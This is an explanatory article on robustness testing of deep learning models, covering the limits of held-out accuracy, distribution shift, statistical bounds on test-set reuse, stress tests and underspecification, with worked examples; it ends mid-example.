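# Robustness testing of deep learning models: what training loss and held-out accuracy leave untested

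## What training loss and held-out accuracy measure

Robustness testing checks how well a trained model performs when its inputs or working conditions differ from the ones its developers used to build and score it. Deep learning models are neural networks with many layers. A training program sets their adjustable numbers, called weights, by working through examples. These networks classify photographs, flag disease on medical scans, write text and, when given tools, act as agents that carry out tasks on a computer.

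Developers usually look first at training loss and held-out accuracy. Training loss is the average penalty for wrong or unsure predictions on the data the network learned from. Held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers on labelled examples kept out of training. Both measure something quite narrow, so a network can do very well on them and still be useless to the people who wanted it. In the letter *High Test-Set Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, describes an engineer who insists that a model did well on the test set while the product manager objects that it doesn't work for the application.

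### Training loss

A classifier assigns a probability to every possible answer. The usual penalty, cross-entropy loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability *p* that it assigned to the right one:

loss = −ln(*p*)

The loss is about 0.01 when the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, 0.69 when it gives 0.5, and about 4.6 when it gives 0.01. The loss grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so one confident mistake can outweigh hundreds of good predictions. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a photo that a classifier scores as 0.21 for cat, 0.69 for chicken and 0.10 for dog. The loss is 0.37 if the animal is a chicken and 2.30 if it is a dog.

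Training lowers the average of these penalties by gradient descent. The program calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. For the chicken photo, one step pushes the chicken score up and the cat and dog scores down, each in proportion to the error in its probability. People care more about the error rate than the loss, but gradient descent can't use the error rate because a tiny change in a weight almost never changes an answer. The error rate is therefore flat nearly everywhere and gives the program no direction in which to move the weights.

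Because of this substitute, the loss keeps falling even after every training answer is right. Suppose a two-way classifier puts 0.9 on the correct label of a training image. Doubling the weights of its last layer doubles its scores, which raises that probability to 0.988 and cuts the penalty from 0.105 to 0.012. No decision changes, so accuracy stays the same. But on a new image where the classifier puts only 0.1 on the correct label, the same doubling makes the wrong prediction more confident and raises the penalty from 2.3 to 4.4.

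A very low training loss can also come from memorising. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a blurry photo that is 60% likely to show a shirt and 40% likely to show a T-shirt. The best possible prediction gives those same probabilities and has an average loss of 0.67. If a network's loss on many such photos is close to zero, it has memorised their individual labels, which doesn't help it classify a new blurry photo.

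### Held-out data

The standard remedy is to score the network on examples it has not seen. Yarin Gal, in the University of Oxford's *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, calls this perhaps the most important rule in machine learning. Developers split their labelled data into three parts. They use the training set to fit the weights, the validation set to choose between versions of the network and decide settings such as when to stop training, and the test set once, at the end, for the final score. The test set has to be separate from the validation set because the version that scores best out of fifty does so partly by luck, which inflates its validation score.

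*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the practice, and much of its authority, to DARPA, the US defence research agency. DARPA had funded machine vision and translation research that promised a great deal, and had trouble telling whether anyone was making progress. In the late 1980s it began to set concrete tasks with public training data and to score the entries on data the entrants had not seen.

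The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's error on its training data and its error on new data from the same source. If the error is 0.1% in training and 4% on the test set, the estimated gap is 3.9 percentage points. A wide gap suggests memorising. A narrow gap is a good sign only for data from that source, because the method assumes that the training, validation and test sets all come from one distribution. The distribution is the process that produces the examples, including which patients turn up, which machines take the pictures, who writes the labels and how common each condition is. Developers normally satisfy this assumption by shuffling a single dataset and splitting it into three.

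In symbols, the test score is the average

(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

over *n* test examples, where *f*(*xᵢ*) is the network's prediction for input *xᵢ*, *yᵢ* is the true label and ℓ is the penalty (for an error rate, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one). What the developers would like to know is the expected error, the same average over an endless supply of examples from the same distribution. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out three conditions under which the first number estimates the second. The test data must be independent of the model, so nobody may train on it. The examples must be independent draws from a single distribution. And there must be enough of them, which is a matter for confidence intervals.

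When the conditions hold, the developers have a guarantee about average performance on future data from the training distribution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe this guarantee as a contract in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. It doesn't cover data from anywhere else or performance on any single case.

Language models train on the same loss, with the next token (a word or a piece of one) as the right answer out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands. But developers mostly test them on sets of questions not drawn from the training text. The same statistics apply to this different distribution, so the score estimates accuracy on more questions of the kind the test's writers produce.

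### From a score to a claim about use

People who buy a model want to know whether it will work for them, and rarely choose it for its accuracy on data from the training distribution. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a measurement supports a larger claim only together with extra assumptions. Concluding from a low training loss that a product is reliable takes three inferences, each with its own assumption.

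In a hypothetical example, a hospital trains a network to flag pneumonia on chest X-rays, using 80,000 of its own images for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. Training loss ends at 0.02, which is the loss of a network that assigns a probability of 0.98 to the correct label every time. The developers then try the network on 2,000 images from a second hospital.

| Invented figures | First hospital (test set) | Second hospital |
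|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Patients' X-rays with pneumonia | 500 | 200 |
| Pneumonias missed | 200 | 110 |
| False alarms | 200 | 130 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 88% |
| Share of pneumonias caught | 60% | 45% |
| Accuracy of a program that never flags anything | 95% | 90% |

Inferring low test error from low training loss assumes that the network learned patterns that hold across the first hospital's X-rays and did not just memorize the 80,000 it saw. A held-out test can check this assumption, but how well it does so depends on how the data were split. If the same patient has one X-ray in the training set and another in the test set, the test images are no longer independent of the model, and the 96% overstates its accuracy on new patients.

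Moving the network to the second hospital introduces a distribution shift, which is any difference between the process that produced the training or test data and the process that produces inputs in use. In his letter, Ng distinguishes two kinds. In data drift, the inputs change, as when a speech recogniser trained on few British speakers becomes popular in the UK. In concept drift, the right answer changes for the same input, as when inflation raises the price of an identical house. The network can stay accurate under either kind only if the features it uses to detect pneumonia are still associated with pneumonia at the new hospital. The first hospital's test set cannot check this, because it has the same quirks as the training set.

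Such quirks can be very good predictors. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they already judged cancerous. Using the ink raises the score on images that contain it, but a clinic that wants to use the network before a doctor has judged the lesion will have no ink. Even with every such giveaway removed, held-out accuracy would not show how a network behaves elsewhere, because one training procedure can produce many networks with equal held-out scores and different behaviour on other data. This problem is called underspecification. In the invented example, accuracy at the second hospital falls to 88%, two points worse than never flagging anyone.

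Reliability in use further requires that the tested conditions cover the conditions of use for as long as the tool is in service, and that the score weighs mistakes the way users would. The second requirement already fails at the first hospital, where the tool is 96% accurate but misses 200 of 500 pneumonias. At the same accuracy, the harm from those misses depends on how the hospital uses the tool. If a flag moves an X-ray up the radiologist's queue, a miss delays the diagnosis somewhat. If nobody reads the unflagged X-rays, a sick patient may be sent home.

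Some errors matter more than others. In Ng's web search example, users forgive a mediocre result when they look for an apple pie recipe, but not a wrong one when they type the name of the site they want. Freiesleben and Zezulka similarly conclude that a benchmark score can guide a policymaker's choice between weather models only if it reflects the consequences of decisions based on the forecasts.

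Conditions also change over time. The hospital will replace its scanners, and staff at the second hospital may well learn to ignore the flags, because 130 of the 220 are false. No set of stored X-rays, however large, can show how staff will respond to the flags.

### Robustness and reliability

Many testers start from the definitions of reliability and robustness that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework 1.0. Both definitions come from an international technical specification. Reliability is the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure ...". Robustness is the ability of a system to "maintain its level of performance under a variety ...". NIST also asks developers to pair every accuracy figure with a realistic test set that represents the conditions of expected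 use. A random sample of the training data may or may not represent those conditions. NIST (2026) has released a draft successor for public comment, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 (SI for "super intelligence").

These definitions leave the tester to decide what "perform as required" means and which circumstances the "variety" includes. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University points out both gaps in an article on research it funded at Stanford. NIST's explanation makes the second gap harder to fill because it extends robustness to uses that nobody anticipated, which nobody can write a test for. In practice, a claim of robustness is meaningful only when it specifies the change, such as blur, a new camera or a deliberate attack.

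The Stanford team turned the words into five measurements. For a network that looks for tumours, the first two are accuracy on images from the same sensor as the training data and accuracy on images from other hospitals' sensors. The third is the ability to recognise images the network can't handle, such as those of an unfamiliar type of tumour. The fourth is calibration, or how well stated probabilities match the facts. For example, fewer than 1% of the images to which the network gives less than a 1% chance of a tumour should contain one. The fifth is accuracy on images that someone has altered to fool the network.

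These five measurements mostly don't rise and fall together, so a tester usually can't measure one and infer the rest. The team evaluated more than 500 models on animal photos, medical images of cancer and satellite pictures of land use, and CSET reports that almost every change to the training improved only one measurement. For example, adding edited copies of the training images helped on slightly different data but had no clear effect on calibration. The main exception was pre-training, which means training a network on a loosely related task first and then adapting it. Pre-training improved reliability in every respect but slightly lowered accuracy on data like the training data, so a developer who went by held-out accuracy alone could have rejected the more reliable network. All three tasks involve images, and the pattern may differ for text.

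### Three types of stress test

If one score cannot replace the others, testers have to check each required behaviour directly. A stress test does this by evaluating the model on inputs chosen to test a specific behaviour that average accuracy does not measure. D'Amour and colleagues describe three types of stress test.

A stratified test divides the ordinary test set into subgroups and scores each one separately. The team tested a network that classifies skin conditions this way, grouping the images by the patient's skin type. This kind of stress test takes the least work because it needs no new images, only a record of which group each one belongs to. Its results are less reliable for small groups. One skin type had just 109 images, so a single extra mistake lowered its accuracy by almost one percentage point.

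A shifted test scores the network on data that differs from the training data in a known way. Testers can alter existing images, for example by adding noise, or collect new ones with a different instrument. D'Amour and colleagues tested a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. They used 287 images from a type of camera not used for the training data. A clinic with that camera would learn more from those 287 images than from the 3,712 in the standard test set.

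Both of these tests yield averages, which can hide patterns in individual answers. A contrastive test therefore uses matched inputs, which differ in one detail, and compares the outputs. In one example from the same paper, a language model scores how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". The tester subtracts one score from the other, and the difference should be zero if the model does not associate doctors with either sex. The test needs no human similarity ratings because it checks only whether the two scores match, but for the same reason, a model that gave every pair of sentences the same score would pass.

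## What can be proved from a held-out score

A held-out score comes with a mathematical guarantee for any network and task. Developers routinely break its conditions by reusing a test set and by giving the model to people the test set doesn't represent. Some of the guarantee still holds, though often less than a developer would want.

### Models fixed before testing

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent numbers between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expected value. Write *R̂* for a model's error rate on *n* test examples and *R* for its expected error on the whole distribution. If the developers fixed the model before testing it, then for any margin ε

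P(|*R̂* − *R*| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε²*n*)

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve:

ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2*n*)

With 10,000 test examples, ε is √(3.69/20,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. A tester who measures 96% accuracy can say that the true accuracy lies between 94.6% and 97.4%, using a method that is wrong at most one time in twenty. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

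Testing more models makes it more likely that at least one score is far off by chance. The union bound accounts for this by adding up the chances of error, so for *k* models the right-hand side becomes 2*k* exp(−2ε²*n*). If the margin must hold for 1,000 models at once, it grows to √(ln(2,000/0.05)/20,000), or about 2.3 points. For a million models it is only 3.0 points, because the margin depends on the logarithm of *k*.

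These margins are wider than necessary because Hoeffding's inequality holds for every possible error rate, including 50%, where scores fluctuate most. At 96% accuracy, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of 0.4 points instead of 1.4. The difference is much bigger with many models. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues calculated exact probabilities for ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, assuming an accuracy of 75.6%. They found that 50,000 images are enough to measure the accuracy of 257,397 models with 95% confidence that every measurement is within one point. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees this for only about 550 models.

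Even the exact figure for the number of testable models is too low for real models, because they tend to fail on the same photographs. Mania and colleagues studied 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that any two were, on average, both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been unrelated. Accounting for this similarity raises the number of testable models about fourfold.

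### Models chosen by looking at earlier scores

All those models have to be fixed before anyone sees a score, but developers seldom work that way. They test a network, look at the result, change something and test again. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst who reuses test data in an ordinary way. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier could beat 50% on new data. Half the examples were for training and half were held out for testing. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training half, kept those that also correlated in the held-out half, and combined them into a classifier. With 500 attributes, the classifier scored over 63% on the held-out half and 50% on fresh data. The held-out score was off by 13 points, when Hoeffding's inequality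 would have allowed an error of 1.4.

The inequality treats the model as fixed and the test examples as random. In the simulation, different holdout examples would have led the analyst to a different classifier, so the classifier was not independent of the examples used to score it. The union bound can repair the proof if it covers every model the analyst might have tested. An exact score on *n* examples can take *n* + 1 values. As Mania and colleagues point out, an analyst with a fixed strategy who has seen *k* − 1 scores could therefore test any of (*n* + 1)^(*k*−1) models next.

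The table applies this count to the thousandth model that a developer tests on the same 10,000 examples.

| What the developer sees after each earlier test | Possible thousandth models | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1.4 points |
| Yes or no, with at most five yeses | about 8 trillion | 4.1 points |
| Yes or no | 2^999 | 19 points |
| The exact score | 10,001^999 | 68 points |

A margin of 68 points is too wide to be useful, though it is a worst case that assumes the developer makes the most damaging use of every score. The table still suggests that a test set will last longer if less is revealed about it.

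Dwork and colleagues do this with a reusable holdout, an algorithm they call Thresholdout. The analyst can do anything with the training data but can reach the holdout data only through the algorithm, which handles each submitted model as follows:

1. It computes the model's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold (4 points, say, plus some random noise), it returns the training accuracy. The analyst learns only that this figure was about right.
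3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout accuracy with noise added and takes one unit from a budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise provides differential privacy, which means that replacing any one example in the holdout set barely changes the probability of any answer. Because the answers barely reveal which examples are in the set, an analyst can't use them to fit a model to those examples. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves that the number of safe queries can grow exponentially with *n*, provided that the number of queries that reveal overfitting grows no faster than *n*².

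The proof is less useful in practice than this suggests. Dwork and colleagues warn that its parameter values are not meant for direct use. They ran their simulation with a lower threshold and a different kind of noise, and the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the truth. The algorithm also suits deep networks poorly, because they nearly always score higher on their training data than on held-out data. If a network has 0.1% training error and 4% test error, almost every query would use up budget at a threshold of 1 point, and at a threshold of 4 points the algorithm might well return 99.9% as an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy.

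*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) aims only for an accurate error estimate for the best model so far, which is all a competition leaderboard needs. The organiser chooses a step size η, say 1 point, and computes each new entry's error on the hidden labels. If the error is lower than the published record by more than η, the organiser publishes it, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise the old record stays up and the entrant learns nothing more. An error rate can fall by a full point only about 100 times, so at most about 100 entries can change the record, however many arrive.

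Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder against an attack in which someone submits random labels many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and enters their majority vote. Each kept submission agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. By a normal approximation, 1,000 random submissions against 4,000 hidden labels produce a final entry that scores about 61% on the leaderboard and 50% on any other data. In the test, an ordinary leaderboard became badly biased as submissions accumulated, while the Ladder's bias stayed within what chance would produce. Blum and Hardt also reran a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 entries and got almost the same ranking as the original. This is good evidence that the Ladder does no harm. It gives little support to the idea that the contest needed the Ladder, because little overfitting had occurred.

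For *k* entries and *n* test examples, the Ladder's proven error is of the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). With 1,000 entries and 10,000 test examples, even the best step size gives a margin of about 16 points, which is too wide to report usefully next to a score. The theorem is more useful for explaining results on real benchmarks. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) recounts that fresh test sets for two image benchmarks point mostly to distribution shift and not to overuse. This may be because researchers who react only when someone clearly beats the record are in effect running the Ladder themselves.

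This explanation gets weaker when a benchmark reports many scores. A new language model might be the best at coding, the cheapest or the safest. As a result, many more entries set a record, and each record reveals something about the test set. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that the test set needs to grow only with log *k* when the number of criteria is fixed, but with √*k* once there are about log *k* criteria. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks, using entries that sent each prompt to one of two existing models at random. When the leaderboard revealed only records in the average score, the attacker came first on the reused test data but not on held-out data in 49% of trials. When it revealed the task scores of every entry that beat each earlier entry on at least one task, the figure was 95%. It is not yet known whether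 ordinary development does similar damage.

AI agents that rewrite their own code can reuse a test set much faster than people do. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same counting argument to these agents. In each round of the experiment, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a classification program. The paper's method, REUSE, compared each change with the current program on a fixed test set and told the language model only which change, if any, it had adopted. REUSE divided the permitted chance of error among all possible histories of adoptions. In runs of 200 rounds, up to 20.7% of the changes that competing methods adopted were not real improvements, compared with 0% for REUSE, whose final programs were within 0.04 points of the best competitor's.

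The drawback is that REUSE requires more evidence as the search goes on. Suppose the test set has 10,000 tasks, each change affects the result on 5% of them, and the permitted chance of error is 5%. In a single comparison, an improvement of about 0.6 points would be enough. By round 100, after five adoptions, the improvement would have to be about 2.2 points. That is still small enough to be useful, probably because REUSE only has to prove that a change helps, not how accurate the program is.

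### Users who differ from the test set

Even a fresh test set can give a misleading score if the model's users differ from the people in the test set. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time on a group that makes up 95% of the test set, and 60% of the time on everyone else. Its average accuracy is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 96.1%. If its users are split evenly between the two groups, accuracy falls to 79%. A larger test set with the same mix would only estimate the 96.1% more precisely.

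Without knowing which groups the model finds hard, a tester can still limit the damage using the total variation distance. TV(*P*, *Q*) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the test distribution *P* and the distribution in use *Q* give to the same event. For any loss ℓ between 0 and 1,

|E_Q[ℓ] − E_P[ℓ]| ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*)

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) proves this in one line. The total variation distance is also the largest difference between the averages of any function with values from 0 to 1 under the two distributions, and the loss is one such function. In the example, the smaller group's share rises from 5% to 50%. If nothing changes within the groups, the distance is 0.45, so accuracy can't drop by more than 45 points. It actually drops by 17.1 points, which is 45% of the 38-point difference in accuracy between the groups.

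The bound is hard to use outside such simple examples. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues note in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2009) that no finite sample gives an accurate estimate of this distance for arbitrary distributions. The distance also includes differences that may not affect accuracy. If a new hospital's scanner prints a small logo on every X-ray and the old hospital's scanner didn't, the distance is 1, and the bound allows any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

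Ben-David and colleagues therefore count only the differences that could affect a chosen family of classifiers. For any classifier *h* in the family, with a source *S* (where the training data came from) and a target *T* (where people will use it),

error_T(*h*) ≤ error_S(*h*) + ½*d*(*S*, *T*) + λ

- error_S(*h*) is the error on the source, which a held-out test set estimates.
- ½*d*(*S*, *T*) measures how differently the family behaves in the two places. Take any two classifiers in the family and compare how often they disagree on the source with how often they disagree on the target. The term is the largest such difference, and estimating it takes no labels.
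- λ is the lowest combined error, source plus target, that any single classifier in the family achieves. It is large if the two places need different answers, for instance because one hospital's doctors call faint shadows pneumonia and the other's don't.

The proof compares *h* with *h*\*, the classifier that achieves λ. On the target, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement on the target exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most ½*d*(*S*, *T*). On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

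The result almost never gives a usable planning number for deep learning. Estimating the middle term from *m* unlabelled examples in each place adds an allowance of 4√((2*V* ln(2*m*) + ln(2/δ))/*m*), where δ is the permitted chance of error and *V* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family is. For a linear classifier with 99 inputs, *V* is 100. With 10,000 examples from each place and δ at 0.05, the allowance alone is 1.78, or an error rate of 178%. Deep networks are far more flexible, so their allowance is larger still. The term λ is also a problem because, according to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), measuring it usually takes some labelled target data. A tester who has enough of those labels can score the model on them directly.

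Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, state that no bound under shift is possible without assumptions, and look for a weaker assumption that still gives a usable bound. They train a second classifier, called a critic, to agree with the model on source data and disagree with it as much as possible on unlabelled target data. Their bound on the rise in error is the rise in disagreement from source to target, plus an allowance for sampling error. The bound is valid if the model's disagreement with the true labels rises no more than its disagreement with the critic.

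The tests covered 11 image datasets. Excluding networks whose training directly undermines the assumption, the bound held for 98.9% of shifts but was off by 15 percentage points on average. A more cautious version held for every shift but was off by 28 points. Four existing methods that estimate the error without bounding it were off by only 7 to 11 points, but they underestimated it in 70% to 88% of cases. A hospital deciding whether to use a diagnostic tool might reasonably prefer the bound, despite its larger average miss, because it rarely underestimates the error.

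Testers who know how the population will change can do much better by reweighting. They multiply the loss on each test example *x* by the density ratio *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*), which is how much more common such an example is in use than in the test set:

E_Q[ℓ] = E_P[(*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)) ℓ]

In the two-group example, each case from the larger group gets a weight of 0.5/0.95, or 0.53, and each case from the smaller group gets 0.5/0.05, or 10. The weighted accuracy is exactly 79%, and the tester needs no new labels to compute it. It is less certain than the unweighted accuracy because half of it depends on the smaller group's 500 cases out of 10,000. By the normal approximation, the margin grows from 0.4 to 2.2 points. Hoeffding's margin grows tenfold, to about 14 points, because a single mistake can now count as ten. Proofs about reweighting, such as the one in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone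 Losses* (2026), therefore depend on a cap on the weights.

Reweighting works only under two conditions. First, the right answer for a given input must be the same in use as in the test data. The error bound for reweighted classifiers in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) relies on this assumption. Second, every kind of input that occurs in use must also occur in the test data. If 10% of users belong to a third group that the test set left out, *p*(*x*) is zero for them and the ratio is undefined. If the other 90% are split evenly between the original groups, overall accuracy could be anything from 71.1% to 81.1%, and reweighting the existing data can't narrow that range. For photographs or text, *p* and *q* are also unknown, so testers have to estimate the ratio.

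### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Some failures are so harmful that even a tiny rate matters, and a test may well finish without producing one. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

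Medical researchers use the rule to plan safety studies. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of 1,250 patients given a painkiller. If none of them had suffered liver problems, the researchers could have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000.

Unlike most of the bounds above, this one is tight. Hoeffding's inequality would give a limit of 2.2% after 3,000 trials without a failure, more than twenty times higher. No other analysis of the same trials could lower the 0.1% limit much without further assumptions, because a system that fails once in 1,000 uses has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure.

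The weakest assumption is that the trials resemble actual use. The trials may also not be independent of each other. Suppose a company runs 300 tasks ten times each. If the system gets the same result each time it repeats a task, the company has evidence from only 300 trials, and the limit is 1%, not 0.1%. Customers will also bring tasks that the company didn't think to test, and some customers will try to make the system fail.

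Testers can also miss failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a report that a treatment caused no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If a company's checks catch only half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles. The limit also applies only to the version that the company tested. To support a claim of at most one failure in a million uses, the company would need three million trials without a failure, and it would have to start again whenever it changed the model.

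## Training experiments in which equal scores hide different models

To find out what a score doesn't measure, researchers train several networks to the same score, vary one thing between them, and compare how they behave on other tests.

### Networks that memorise random labels

The best-known experiment compares models with equal training accuracy. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. A photograph of a frog might now be labelled "truck", and nothing in the picture could help a network predict that label. They trained standard image networks on the relabelled photographs without changing the training settings.

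A small version of the Inception network, with 1.6 million weights, fitted all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images perfectly, whether their labels were true or random. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, about what guessing gives. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images and 1,000 classes, a larger version memorised 95% of the random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can reproduce any labelling of *n* examples with *d* inputs each. For CIFAR-10's training set, that is about 103,000 weights.

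This rules out any explanation of good test scores that would apply equally to both sets of labels, as several standard ones do. Some rely on a family of networks having limited flexibility, but one measure of flexibility, Rademacher complexity, is essentially the family's ability to fit random labels, and here it is close to its maximum. Another, uniform stability, depends on how much the trained network changes when one training example changes, but not on what the labels are. The usual precautions against memorising, such as training on randomly cropped copies of the images, don't account for the good scores either. They raised Inception's test accuracy by only about three points, to 89.05%.

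Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why a sharper bound of the same kind wouldn't help. Suppose the labels are noisy, so that even the best possible classifier *h*\* has an error rate of *q*. A network *ĥ* that fits every training label has zero training error, so

test error − training error = error(*ĥ*) ≥ error(*h*\*) = *q*

If *q* is 10%, the gap is at least 10 points however much data the developers collect. No valid theorem can guarantee a smaller gap for such a network, even if its test error is the lowest possible.

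The random-label experiment does not show that networks memorise when the labels are real. Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the ImageNet version and measured how differently the classes use a network's connections. This class separation was 0.008 in an untrained Inception network, 0.012 in one that had fitted random labels, and 0.365 in one trained normally. The comparison includes only one memorising network. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) proves that linear models with enough weights can also memorise any training set.

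A network's size, like its training loss, is a poor guide to its test error. In the textbook account, test error falls as a model grows, then rises as the model becomes just large enough to memorise its training data. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues reported that test error can fall again if the model keeps growing, sometimes below its earlier minimum, a pattern known as double descent. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that this pattern is disputed. Curth and colleagues argue that for several methods the second descent disappears under a better measure of model size, but they do not address deep networks.

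### Language models with equal loss

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) compared language models with nearly equal loss on new text. They generated artificial text from programs whose probabilities they knew, so they could calculate the lowest loss any model could reach. For text from a randomly generated grammar, this minimum was 3.196. They trained models to fill in masked words until the loss was almost that low. Then they froze each model and trained a linear classifier on its internal representations to do a different task, such as identifying a hidden grammatical category.

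| Model | Loss | Task A accuracy | Task B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training that also aims to harm later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of the correct probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has a perfect loss but the worst results on later tasks, because it contains the right probability for every masked word and nothing else those tasks could use.

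A toy case from the same paper shows how this happens. A model is given strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and has to fill in one hidden bracket. It can do this by counting how many more brackets open than close, or by memorising the strings through a large collection of random features. Both methods fill every gap correctly, but only the count is useful for a later task with strings that don't balance. Liu and colleagues prove that, in this toy case, the perfect solution that transfers is the flattest one, meaning its loss rises most slowly when the weights change. They also prove, under some assumptions, that the randomness in gradient descent keeps pushing the weights towards flatter solutions after the loss has stopped falling. This may be why longer training improved accuracy on later tasks by 1.6 to 4.0 points while the loss stayed level.

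The gap between the first two rows of the table overstates the practical problem, since nobody sabotages a model in ordinary development. Without any sabotage, larger models still did better than smaller ones at the same loss, by 2.0 to 6.9 points, but this was also on artificial text. On real text, models do not get as close to the lowest possible loss as these did, and a lower loss usually goes with better results.

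### Loss and accuracy can pick different checkpoints

Equal or better loss can also mislead developers within a single training run. They save a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, after each pass through the training data, and usually keep the one with the lowest loss or the highest accuracy on the validation set. The checkpoint with the lowest loss may not have the highest accuracy, because the loss on new images can rise while accuracy stays the same, as in the first section's example of doubled weights.

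Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, measured how much test performance this choice can lose. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on two sets of photographs and small networks on 26 tables of data. They compared each chosen checkpoint's test score with the best test score in the same run. For image networks trained with cross-entropy, the gap at the 95th percentile of runs was 18.3% of the best accuracy when choosing by validation loss and 1.8% when choosing by validation accuracy. If the best checkpoint was 80% accurate, the chosen one would be 65.4% accurate in the first case and 78.6% in the second. Part of any such gap is luck, because the best test score in a run is the maximum of many noisy scores.

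The ranking can reverse if the same measure also decides when to stop training. For the tabular data, Apicella and colleagues used macro-F1, a score that gives every class equal weight. When all the checkpoints were available, choosing by macro-F1 lost 17.1% at the 95th percentile and choosing by loss lost 31.2%. When training stopped after 20 passes without improvement, macro-F1 lost 43.4% and loss lost 33.5%. This is probably because a score based on right and wrong answers moves in steps, so it can go 20 passes without a new high while the network is still improving. A developer with the resources to do so should probably finish the run and then choose by the score that matters in use. Apicella and colleagues did not test language models.

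### Underspecification

Even with a fixed rule for choosing checkpoints, a second run will produce a different network. Training starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in random order, and a number called the random seed determines both. D'Amour and colleagues studied the effects of changing little more than the seed.

Training is underspecified if it could return any of many different networks whose expected loss on the training distribution is close to the lowest that the network design can achieve. This does no harm if the networks all behave alike in use. If they don't, the choice between them is arbitrary, because the only grounds for choosing, the training and validation scores, are equal.

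*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) tries to measure this problem. It defines the degree of underspecification as the share of *F* taken up by the largest set of networks that all have low training and validation loss but almost always give different answers from one another on shifted data. The definition doesn't quite work as written, because it is for yes-or-no questions, and three networks can't all give different answers to one. It is still a fair description of the problem.

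D'Amour and colleagues give an example with no neural network in it. In a simple model of an epidemic, each infected person infects others at a rate β and stays infectious for *D* days on average. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, so the number of infected people *I* grows as

d*I*/d*t* ≈ (β − 1/*D*) *I*

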